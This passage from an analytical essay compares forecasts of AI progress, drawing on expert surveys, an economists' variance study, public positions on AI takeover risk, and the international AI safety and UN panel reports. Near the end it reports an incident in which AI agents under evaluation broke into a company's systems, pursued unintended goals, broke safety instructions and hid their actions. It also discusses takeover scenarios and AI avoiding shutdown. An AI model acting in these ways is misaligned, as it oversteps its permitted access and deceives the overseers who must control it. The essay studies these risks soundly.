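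Small changes in wording have caused trouble more recently too. In 2025 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey, produced the widely repeated result that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the question asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress. An expert certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and 77% "moderate" would also have answered 23%, despite seeing no chance that most of the panel would choose "rapid". After critics pointed this out, the organisers changed the wording of their report.

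### Medians and the views behind them

LEAP surveys AI scientists, economists, industry and policy specialists, superforecasters and members of the public every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes the fourth round, held in November and December 2025. Respondents forecast what share of a benchmark's very hard programming problems the best AI system would solve by the end of 2030. The median expert expected 33%, while a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% by solving five of 15 problems, each worth almost seven percentage points.

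Forecasters can also agree on a number but disagree about the reasons for it. The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, and superforecasters expected 86. Some panellists attributed such growth to an investment bubble, while others thought AI agents would earn companies enough to justify it. The two groups would react very differently to a fall in technology shares.

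Medians are least informative about rare disasters. If nine forecasters put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1% and the tenth puts it at 20%, the median is 0.1% and the average is about 2%. A reader who sees only these two figures can't tell that one forecaster thinks the risk is far higher than the others do, or whether that forecaster has a good argument.

In LEAP's ninth round, experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's population. They put it at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts this with a 25% chance of human extinction that it attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But Amodei reportedly said that things could go "really, really badly", which could include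 disasters that leave most people alive. The two estimates are still far apart, but they measure different outcomes.

Summarizing a survey adds further interpretation. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment objected that a blog post about LEAP's fifth round made superforecasters sound more optimistic about AI's forecasting ability than the full report did. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but readers can check its complaint against the full report.

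Unlike a single survey, a panel lets researchers ask the same question again, which helps them tell whether experts changed their minds or different experts replied. LEAP first repeated a question in its eighth round, using one from its first round in the summer of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth round, which covered AI's overall impact on society and the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

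### Whether current methods are enough, and how fast progress could become

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, separates three stages that forecasts often mix: what AI can do, where people deploy it and how it transforms society. Two of the main disputes, or cruxes, concern the first stage. Experts disagree about whether larger versions of current systems can reach AGI and how quickly capabilities would improve as AI approached that level.

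The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked about the first crux in a survey for its 2025 panel on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered only current approaches, and companies also develop new ones, so people are mistaken when they take the result as a forecast that AI progress will stall. Someone who expected AGI in 2028 from larger models combined with one new idea could honestly have answered "very unlikely".

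METR published a pilot study about the second crux in 2025. AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that six years of progress would take place in two, which is three times the normal rate, and superforecasters gave 8%. METR has since estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate. That makes the 20% easier to defend, but it is still well below three times. The pilot study is too small to rely much on its exact percentages.

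### What economists expect if AI progress is rapid

The study by Karger and colleagues, which the United Nations panel cites, deals with the later stages. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and research institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Karger and colleagues described three levels that AI might reach by 2030:

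- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and can finish years of research in months or days.

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. Participants gave each scenario a probability, then forecast the economy both overall and if a particular scenario came true. Karger and colleagues measured employment with the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The rate was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

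| Group | Median chance of rapid progress | Annual growth in the late 2040s if progress is rapid | Participation in 2050, overall forecast | Participation in 2050 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 15% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 19% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

On average, economists gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61% chance, yet their median forecast for growth was an ordinary 2.5% a year. In their written explanations, they most often cited the decades companies took to make good use of electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Even if AI progressed rapidly, they expected growth no faster than in the United States after the Second World War, far below the 30% a year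 some researchers have discussed.

The economists were much less certain about participation under rapid progress than their medians suggest. When Karger and colleagues pooled the forecasts for that scenario in 2050, the middle 80% of the distribution ran from about 45% to 65%. Tens of millions of Americans would have left the workforce at the low end of that range, while participation at the high end would be above today's level.

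The forecasts may also be too conservative. The survey displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have stayed too close to it. Few people have experience forecasting an economy in which machines outperform humans at most tasks, so participants may have had only past growth rates to start from.

In these forecasts, greater wealth did not bring greater happiness. Economists expected average life satisfaction in 2050 to be slightly lower under rapid progress than under slow progress, at 6.5 rather than 6.7 on a ten-point scale. LEAP's tenth round found a similar contrast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes forecasts of a ten-year increase in life expectancy and more than a million fewer deaths from disease.

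### Where the disagreement lies

The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. If so, a sceptic and an enthusiast would make similar economic forecasts once they agreed on how capable AI would become. Karger and colleagues tested this with the law of total variance, using the scenario for AI progress in place of policy. The total variance is the average variance within scenarios plus the variance between the scenarios' averages. For this calculation, they combined the slow and moderate scenarios into one.

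They illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%. Their average probability of rapid progress is 25%. Their average growth forecast is 7.6% with rapid progress and 2.24% without it. The first forecaster counts for more in the 7.6% figure because they gave rapid progress a higher probability. The variance between scenarios is 0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)², or about 5.4. The total variance, including each forecaster's uncertainty within the scenarios, is about 6.0, so 89% of it lies between scenarios. This means the two forecasters would learn a lot about the economy by finding out how capable AI will be.

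For the real economists, only 5% of the variance in growth forecasts for 2030 came from differences between scenarios. Karger and colleagues then split both this part and the rest into each forecaster's own uncertainty and the disagreement between forecasters.

| Share of the total variance | Economists, growth in 2030 | Economists, participation in 2050 | AI experts, participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
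| Each forecaster's uncertainty about the economy within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% | 34.0% |
| Disagreement about the economy within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% | 61.7% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

Most of the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between them. They disagree much more about how AI will affect the economy than about how quickly it will improve. Among AI experts forecasting participation in 2050, disagreement within scenarios accounts for more than half of the variance.

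This is mainly because, as the published figures imply, rapid progress raised the economists' average growth forecast for 2030 by only about one percentage point. The economists also considered rapid progress unlikely, and an unlikely scenario adds little variance. But even if the chance of rapid progress were 50% instead of 14%, differences between scenarios would still account for only about 8% of the variance.

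Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about AI. The economists' median growth forecasts for those two scenarios were 2.0% and 2.6%, so separating them would move only about 3% of the total variance from within scenarios to between them. It is harder to deal with the possibility that people imagined different things when they read the same description. One economist might picture "rapid" progress with excellent robots and another with clumsy ones. The calculation would then treat a disagreement about technology as an economic one. Karger and colleagues found few signs of this in the written explanations, where people who departed from the description mostly did so in the same direction, towards better software and slower robotics.

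LEAP provides some further support. In February 2026 its panel answered a shorter version of the survey, and the median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, double the figure in the main study. But the median growth forecast for 2030 under rapid progress was 3.0%, close to the main study's 3.3%. We would expect this if beliefs about AI and beliefs about the economy were largely separate. Because different people took part, it doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind about AI while keeping the same view of the economy.

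### Why the finding does not make policy unimportant

Slowing or speeding up AI could still matter even though AI progress accounts for so little of the variance, because the economists were forecasting growth, employment and wealth. A policy that prevented a catastrophe or stopped one company from gaining too much power could be extremely valuable while barely affecting an economist's growth forecast for 2030.

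Most economic policies would also have their effects within a scenario. Suppose two economists both expect rapid progress, but one expects the government to retrain workers and the other expects it to do nothing. Their different employment forecasts would count as disagreement within the rapid scenario, along with any disagreement about how quickly hospitals will buy new software. The large variance within scenarios could therefore include a large effect of policy, a small one or none.

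Karger and colleagues also asked about policies directly, and the answers suggest that some would have large effects. Economists expected a federal job guarantee to raise participation in 2030 by one to two percentage points, and a universal basic income of $1,000 a month to lower it by two. Participation would therefore differ by at least three points between the two policies, more than the 2.2 points between the economists' forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. But they gave each policy less than a 1% chance of adoption by the end of 2026, so neither could have added much to the variance.

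People with similar forecasts can still disagree about policy. The public's overall forecasts for growth and participation differed only modestly from the economists', but 57% of the public supported the job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists. Better forecasts of AI would probably not settle that disagreement, because people also differ about how much government should do and who should pay for it.

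### Three positions on what can change

Surveys break opinion into separate questions, while people who argue publicly about AI usually defend a whole picture of the future. The following experts disagree about AI's course, though none of them thinks it is entirely fixed. The AI Futures Project expects AI to automate AI research and then improve very quickly. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan explain in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) why they think institutions will set the pace of change. Paul Christiano, who invented a method of training AI from human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, fears that AI could soon take over.

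| Position | What it treats as fixed | What it treats as open | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Without a deliberate slowdown, automated research leads to superintelligence | Whether companies and governments slow down, and whether people stay in control | AI does most AI research, but progress doesn't speed up |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Capabilities keep improving and capable models stay widely available, but people and organisations change more slowly | How institutions adapt, and how well society withstands harm | AI does open-ended research well and organisations reorganise around it within months |
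| Christiano | On their present course, companies may build superintelligence before anyone can reliably control it | Whether companies stop improving their algorithms and secure their models first | Researchers find a control method that keeps working as AI becomes more capable |

The AI Futures Project became widely known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. In the story, AI agents take over programming and then research at a leading American company, and each generation helps to build the next. In one ending, the company keeps racing against China and loses control of its AI, and in the other, it slows down and people remain in charge. The group therefore treats the arrival of superintelligence as close to fixed if nobody intervenes, but its consequences as very open.

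That view depends on how strong the feedback loop is and whether anyone interrupts it. The funder Macroscopic Ventures commissioned professional forecasters to estimate the chance of an interruption. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar reports that they gave a 19% chance that deliberate slowing would delay by at least a year the development of AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental work. Oscar estimates that including all the possible delays pushes the AI Futures Project's median date seven to nine months later. This estimate assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether such AI is one year away or ten. If it is one year away, governments might not have time to act, but they might also be more frightened.

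Narayanan and Kapoor first set out their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society without becoming independent agents. They reject the idea that AI will decide its own future. They argue that companies must turn an invention into useful products, and that people must then learn to use them and reorganise their work around them. Each step takes time, especially in areas such as medicine where mistakes are dangerous.

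In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues extended this into a criticism of two camps. The first, which they call technological determinism, believes that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle to change. They place many AI chief executives in this camp, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing AI as the main way to stay safe. The second camp treats existing professions and rules as permanent and tries to make AI fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to change. If clinical trials prevent AI from producing new medicines quickly, for example, they think reformers should ask how to test medicines faster.

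They take the automation of AI research seriously but doubt that current evaluations measure it well. Most evaluations use tasks whose answers a computer can check, and AI has improved quickly on such tasks. When Kapoor and colleagues asked AI agents to carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models.

This is useful evidence, but a company may not need AI that can write a good paper. Much AI research has a measurable goal, such as a lower loss or a faster training run, and computers can check whether an experiment has achieved it. Agents could greatly speed up this work even if they remain poor at choosing research questions. The disagreement with the AI Futures Project is then about how much of AI research a computer can check, and whether human researchers can do the rest quickly enough.

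Christiano's warning is the most urgent of the three. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that in his November lectures in Toronto, he described "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. This is a change of mind for Christiano, who had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and developers to make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

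EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that Christiano sees a 10% chance of an AI takeover within a year and a nearly 50% chance within three. The three-year figure assumes that AI companies take no proactive steps. If the one-year figure does too, the risk would be about 25% in each of the second and third years, assuming no takeover before then. Most of the danger would then come after the first year, which would leave some time to act.

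In an interview summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gave a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He thinks no current method has better than even odds of letting people control such a system. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal a model during rapid progress, and American companies would no longer feel able to slow down even if they saw their own AI behaving dangerously. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies should stop improving their algorithms "right now".

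Definitions alone can't explain the gap between Christiano's forecast and LEAP's 0.3% by 2030. A takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, and Christiano's higher figure, 50%, applies only if companies fail to act. But even if only half of all takeovers would kill that many people, and companies had a 90% chance of preventing the danger entirely, his figure would fall to 2.5%, still about eight times LEAP's. The median panellist must also disagree with him about how soon such AI could exist, how hard it would be to control, or both.

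### Putting disagreeing forecasters together

People can still disagree about AI risk after months of discussion, which suggests that they don't disagree only because they have read different things. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest mostly experts on particular risks. They spent months forecasting in teams and had a financial incentive to write persuasive arguments. At the end, the median AI expert still put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

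A smaller project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), then looked for the reasons for the disagreement. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to read, discuss and forecast over eight weeks. Neither group moved far towards the other. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

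The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the most useful questions they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point out of 20. Important evidence can have little effect on a disagreement if both sides already expect it or interpret it differently.

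The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years, while the worried group gave 40%. The sceptics expected powerful AI to develop more slowly than the worried group did, and thought people would have time to notice problems and respond. They thought the speed of progress would largely determine how much choice later generations still had.

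People with opposing public positions have also found some agreement by writing together. In November 2025, members of the AI Futures Project joined Narayanan and Kapoor in publishing a list of shared views in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could automate nearly all intellectual work, and that such AI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They still disagreed about how soon it might arrive. They also agreed that companies should be more transparent about their models, and that governments should be able to detect a secret burst of AI-driven progress.

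## How the international scientific reports describe the future of AI

People with opposing views of AI have also worked together on the scientific reports that governments use. The writing group for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* included Sayash Kapoor, who thinks institutions will set the pace of change, and Tom Davidson, who takes seriously the possibility that AI will take over AI research and accelerate it. Kapoor's co-author Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project was an informal reviewer.

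### Who writes the Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio, the chair, has final responsibility. Bengio and colleagues describe a writing team of more than 30 people with full discretion over the content. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A complete draft then goes to the senior advisers, companies, civil society groups, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers decide which comments to adopt.

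The advisory panel gives only technical feedback, so a government's nominee can object to a sentence but can't block it. Governments have much more power over the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where their delegates approve the summaries for policymakers line by line.

Neither industry nor government could dictate the content of the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), but the writers considered comments from industry leaders and adopted some of them. The official description's claim that neither had any influence is therefore too strong. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 edition, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, helps to run the secretariat.

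The 2026 edition's list of countries with nominees on the advisory panel includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. The lack of an American nominee probably changed the text very little, since nominees only comment and many of the writers work at American universities. It could have more effect on how American officials receive the report.

According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or any government. When the writers report "little expert consensus" about the future, they are therefore giving their reading of the research. They don't publish a count of what the contributors expect, so policymakers can't tell whether the contributors were evenly split or a few disagreed with everyone else.

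### From adjectives to scenarios

The series began in May 2024 with the UK government's interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The first full report followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

| Edition | How fast AI might progress | What human decisions do |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, with experts divided | Significantly affect AI's future |
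| January 2025 | The same three possibilities, even in the coming months and years | Determine AI's future |
| February 2026 | Progress up to 2030 could stall, slow down, continue or accelerate, with little consensus on which is likeliest | Shape AI's trajectory |

The 2026 edition expresses about as much uncertainty as the 2024 edition, but it describes the possibilities in more detail. The first two editions mostly used adjectives such as "rapid", and nobody can check in 2030 whether progress was "rapid" without an agreed definition. The 2026 edition adds forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios that each describe what AI could do. It does not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

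The change from "determine" to "shape" may be only an edit, but "shape" is easier to defend. If a technical limit stopped progress, people's choices would still shape AI's future but wouldn't fully determine it.

The writers also had trouble keeping up with events. They finished the January 2025 report in early December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced strong results for its reasoning model o3. Bengio added a chair's note warning that the pace of progress might stay high or even increase. In October and November 2025, the team published two short updates between the annual reports, one on capabilities and their implications for risk and one on technical safeguards and risk management. They focused on new evidence and left the longer-term outlook to the next full report.

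Even a scenario in which progress "continues" covers a wide range of outcomes. If the time horizon at 80% success started at 30 minutes in January 2026 and doubled every seven months, as in the Safety Report, it would double almost seven times by January 2030, to tasks of about 58 hours, or seven working days. If it doubled every four months, the fast end of the UN panel's range, it would double 12 times, to tasks of about 2,000 hours, or a full working year.

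The projections for computing power also need careful reading. A box at the start of the 2026 report's section on future capabilities gives a possible 125-fold increase by 2030, while the text gives roughly 3,000-fold, apparently because the two figures start from different dates. A minister's adviser who read only the box could get a very different impression from one who read only the text.

### Where the Safety Report leaves room for choice

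The interim report rejected the idea that AI's future was inevitable and listed some of the things societies could decide, including who develops AI, which problems it is designed to solve, who benefits and how much risk people accept. The list covers AI's form, ownership and effects, but not which capabilities arrive or when. The 2025 report had much the same emphasis and warned that uncertainty can make people fatalistic.

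In the introduction to the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues say that people's decisions will shape AI's trajectory, but they cite no evidence for this there. Human decisions play a much smaller part in the section on capabilities by 2030, which cites dozens of sources. The writers attribute faster or slower progress mainly to technical limits, data, energy, chips, investment and AI's contribution to its own development.

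Investment is a human decision. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million and expect the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Only a few companies can spend that much, so their choices could change the pace of progress for everyone. Bengio and colleagues mostly describe governments as having to prepare. They recommend planning for several scenarios and say regulators will need rules that still work if progress speeds up. They mention export controls and national regulations as possible barriers to both development and use, but only in a passage about deployment.

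The international scientific reports give people a larger role in how AI spreads. Medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into hospitals and training for doctors. Forecasters expected self-driving vehicles to remain limited in 2030, partly because of cultural resistance and opposition from regulators. Some experts think such delays will shrink once organisations see clear benefits, while others think institutions always need years to adapt.

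The 2026 report therefore gives much stronger support to the view that AI's use and risks are open than to the view that its capabilities are. It doesn't claim that governments can't slow or redirect research, but a reader who went straight to the section on capabilities could easily conclude that governments can only adapt.

### The UN panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a different origin and settles disagreements differently. Countries committed to creating it in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, and the General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026. They come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

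In the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Bengio described how the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI worked. Its members divided into seven working groups, each open to the rest of the panel, and met in Madrid in April. A smaller group of volunteers then handled urgent editorial decisions. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, in time for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting where governments discuss AI policy. In a United Nations transcript of the launch, Ressa says they wrote the report in "about a month and a half".

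The Safety Report goes through several rounds of outside review, whereas Bengio said only that the UN panel might consult outside experts later. The panel's hurry led to some inconsistencies. Its summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the economics chapter gives roughly 60% of employment in the United States, compared with 1940. A reader of the summary could mistake an American statistic for a global one.

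The panel describes its text as a broad consensus and does not expect any member to endorse every point. Ressa told governments that they were receiving "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people who must agree move towards the centre. But a compromise near the centre can be higher than the minimum everyone accepts. If five members put a risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%, all five would accept that it is at least 1%, but a compromise in the middle would be 5%, which two of them consider too high. That members need not endorse every point suggests that the report contains some compromises of this kind, so readers can't assume that every warning in it is the minimum on which all 40 members agree.

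The General Assembly also restricted the panel to non-military uses of AI. This leaves out military competition, one of the main reasons to think AI's path is fixed. The panel warns that competition between companies could produce a race to the bottom on safety, but it can't examine whether armed forces would accept limits on AI, even though an agreement to slow development might depend on that.

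### One sequence of stages, and many choices

The panel's chapter on AI science has a list headed "possible future artificial intelligence trajectories", but the list contains only one sequence.

| Stage | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Short term | Larger models, widespread reasoning models, and early agents that handle real tasks |
| Medium term | Models that simulate the world and reason about causes, coordinated networks of agents, AI combined with robotics, mature tools for understanding how models work, and established governance frameworks |
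| Long term | Agents that organise and improve themselves, exponential acceleration, AI as a participant in the economy, and a merging with fields such as quantum computing and biotechnology |

The panel gives no dates or probabilities for these stages. It says shortages of energy and good data are holding back steady progress, but it describes no future in which progress stops. It places governance frameworks in the medium term alongside better robots, as if governments were certain to produce them. In the chapter summary, the panel says the field is advancing "ultimately" towards self-improving systems, which makes them sound like the expected outcome rather than one possibility.

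At the launch, Bengio called uncertainty "a very important point" in the panel's report. He said that there were many plausible scenarios and that companies might hit a wall the following month, although he saw no evidence of a plateau. His account fits the four scenarios in the Safety Report better than the single sequence in the panel's science chapter. Both co-chairs also said at the launch that progress was accelerating. The panel's report is less consistent about this. In the science chapter the panel says that progress is "potentially" accelerating, in the executive summary that it is accelerating in some areas, and in the opening chapter that measurements show AI capabilities accelerating.

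Other parts of the Preliminary Report give choice a much larger role. In a passage about conflicting national rules for AI, the panel writes that "fragmentation is not fate" and that countries can still coordinate oversight. It also says the benefits of general-purpose AI depend on policy and institutional choices. Electricity, for example, reached factories decades before it clearly raised productivity, because owners first had to redesign their factories around electric motors.

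The panel's discussion of persuasion shows that developers' choices can also change what a model does. Training after the first stage made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions increased persuasiveness by up to 27%. Developers who started with the same model could therefore produce systems with very different effects on public debate. The panel calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable". These results are good evidence that the form a capability takes is open, but weaker evidence that developers could keep persuasive AI from existing, because the panel reports that people can adapt even small open-source models to be as persuasive as the leading ones.

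These two strands are compatible, since AI could become able to improve itself whatever governments do while its social effects still depend on policy. But the panel doesn't argue for that combination or explain why policy would influence effects so much and capabilities so little. The simplest explanation is that different working groups drafted the chapters in a hurry.

The co-chairs' statements lean towards the open view. In a United Nations press release, Ressa warned that humanity would miss AI's benefits "if the world keeps moving along this trajectory", which implies that the world could change course. At the launch, Bengio said that society could choose to develop AI that puts honest and factual answers first, even if this were less profitable. That choice would change the technology itself as well as how people use it.

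### What the panel says it doesn't know

The panel lists seven examples of areas where the evidence is too weak for confident conclusions:

- **Productivity:** whether gains on individual tasks will add up to gains for the whole economy.
- **Jobs:** how AI will affect employment, and whether new work will be good work that many people can get.
- **Biological and chemical attacks:** how much AI increases the risk from people outside governments, and under what conditions.
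- **Environment:** how much energy, water and material AI uses over its whole life, for which there is no standard measure.
- **Supply chain:** the full effects of everything from mining and chipmaking to data labelling and waste.
- **Governance:** whether existing rules and voluntary commitments work in practice.
- **People and societies:** how millions of individual conversations with AI add up to effects on culture, politics and trust.

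The gap in evidence about governance is the hardest to reconcile with the rest of the report. Elsewhere the panel says that most of the instruments governments need already exist and that the open question is how to apply them. It has identified more than 40 types, including laws, technical standards and company commitments, but found that people rarely measure whether these instruments work. If they don't work, applying them more widely would achieve little, and governments may need new ones.

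The list also omits the future of AI's capabilities. In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues treat this as a major gap. They say researchers can't reliably predict when a capability will appear, know little about what could hold progress back, and have hardly any evidence on how strongly AI will speed up its own development. The UN panel's list contains only examples, so the panel's members may well agree that this is a gap. But the omission makes the single sequence in the science chapter look more certain than it is.

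The panel's account of economists' disagreements has a similar problem. At the launch, Bengio said economists typically disagree because they have different expectations of where AI is going. But in the economics chapter, the panel cites Karger and colleagues' finding that most of the variance in forecasts lay within scenarios for AI progress rather than between them, and concludes that the debate is about how labour markets absorb AI. That conclusion is closer to the evidence than Bengio's remark but still goes slightly too far, because much of the variance was individual economists' uncertainty rather than disagreement among them.

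### The first brief: agents that broke into a real company

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can also publish short briefs on urgent subjects. It released the first on 21 September 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes Bengio as saying that three conditions for losing control of AI had occurred together outside a laboratory. The agents had a goal their developers didn't intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that let them do so.

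The panel offers two interpretations of the incident. The immediate one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping up with capabilities. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Companies could prevent similar incidents with methods other industries already use if poor security was the whole problem. But if training is also at fault, better security will help for a while, but a more capable agent may get around it.

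In the brief, the panel separates what happened from what might happen with more capable agents. It neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats its uncertainty as a sign that people will stay in control. This is more careful than the science chapter's sequence, because readers can tell the observations from the projection.

The brief may appear to contradict the Safety Report partly because the two define loss of control differently. Seven months earlier, Bengio and colleagues said in the Safety Report that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, which they defined as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The panel's definition is broader and covers any situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. An incident that people eventually stopped could meet the panel's definition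 but not the Safety Report's.

### Criticism of both bodies

Some of the criticism is older than the reports. Before the 2023 Bletchley summit, which led to the Safety Report, more than 100 organisations and campaigners signed an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity. They thought it concentrated on distant risks from the most advanced AI and neglected people whom AI was already harming, such as workers dismissed by an algorithm. The 2025 report partly addressed this objection by covering bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage.

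The 2026 edition then dropped those subjects. It justifies this on the grounds that the most advanced AI is the least well understood scientifically, and that the UN panel covers the wider effects. This is a sensible division of work if policymakers read both reports. Those who read only the Safety Report will miss several of the effects that laws and institutions influence most.

When the UN General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, the United States voted against and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel's defenders point out that it has no power to regulate. Ressa argued that governments in Washington, Beijing and Manila can all use its findings because it doesn't tell them what to do.

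Others question the panel's independence from industry. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the panel has close ties to donors who helped finance the AI companies it assesses, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The UN's usual assurances are that members serve in a personal capacity and that it doesn't review their findings, but these rules protect the panel more from governments and officials than from donors.

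A financial tie doesn't show that anyone changed the text, and parts of the report criticize the companies. The panel complains, for instance, that the public must largely rely on developers' goodwill for assurance that AI is safe. But the panel also relies on those companies for evidence. Its discussion of Anthropic's Mythos model, which found serious flaws in widely used software, draws partly on Anthropic's own publications. Independent tests would reduce this dependence, whatever the donors' motives.

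The two bodies also overlap, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, are members of the UN panel. The panel cites the Safety Report repeatedly, including for the "evidence dilemma", the problem that policymakers may have to act before they have good evidence. When both reports contain the same claim, it is worth checking whether it rests on separate research.

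At the launch, several journalists asked why the panel makes no recommendations. Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera asked why it hadn't proposed an international body to examine new models before their release. An AFP reporter said that years of describing climate change had not been enough, and asked whether the panel should at least be able to say where a particular course would lead. Bengio replied that truth and preferences are different, and that mixing them distorts the truth. He noted that panel members can still take part in policy debates as individuals, and that governments can negotiate in the Global Dialogue.

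This is a good answer to Elizondo, but it leaves part of the AFP reporter's question open. Whether a policy would lead to a particular result is a factual question that researchers can investigate without supporting the policy. IPCC scientists do this when they compare global warming under high and low emissions. In their chapters on future capabilities, neither the Safety Report nor the UN panel compares how far AI would advance with and without a specific policy. Any such estimate would be very uncertain, as the AI Futures Project's attempt to model waiting periods shows. But it would give governments some idea of how much difference their decisions could make, which a general statement that decisions matter cannot do.

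## How official AI scenarios for 2030 are built

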